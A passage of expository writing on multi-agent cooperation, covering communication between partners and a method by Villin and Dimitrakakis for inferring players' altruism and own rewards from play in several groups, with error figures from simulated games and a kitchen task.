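A partner can't prove that it is cooperative by saying so, because a selfish partner can say the same thing. Communication is more useful when both players want to cooperate but hold different reference policies, since they can avoid punishing each other by explaining what they expect. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest communication as a way to choose between several forms of cooperation, and Lerer and Peysakhovich propose adding it to strategies like amTFT.

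Watching a partner play with others can help an agent separate what the partner wants for itself from how much it cares about others. Suppose Blue always leaves red coins for Red. Blue may care about Red, or it may not want red coins. If Blue then plays with Green, in a game where taking red coins hurts nobody, and takes them, it probably left them earlier for Red's sake.

Villin and Dimitrakakis develop this idea mathematically. In a group of $n$ players, they assume that player $i$ maximises

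$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is the player's own reward and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism. They prove that an observer with perfect knowledge of the players' policies can recover each player's altruism exactly, and its own rewards up to a constant, if it sees each player in two groups that differ enough in how the others affect the game.

They then tested the idea with simulated agents in three-player games. An error of 1 in the table below is what random guessing would produce, and every method saw the same total amount of play:

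| Method | Error in altruism, one group | Error in altruism, several groups |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes only that players are close to optimal | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Assumes that players are in a noisy equilibrium | 0.059 | 0.040 |

Seeing several groups helped the first method much more than the second. The second already did well with one group, probably because the simulated players were in the noisy equilibrium it assumes. A correct assumption about how players respond to each other can therefore replace some of the evidence from other groups, but an observer of real people wouldn't know whether the assumption was correct.

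In another experiment, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. With data from all three pairs instead of one, the first method's error in estimating each chef's own rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016. An AI partner that relies on wrong estimates to help a chef may get in the way instead.

The approach is harder to apply to conditional cooperators. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that players know each other's rewards and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone. A reciprocator that helps Red and refuses to help Green breaks the second assumption, so the method would need another explanation for the difference.
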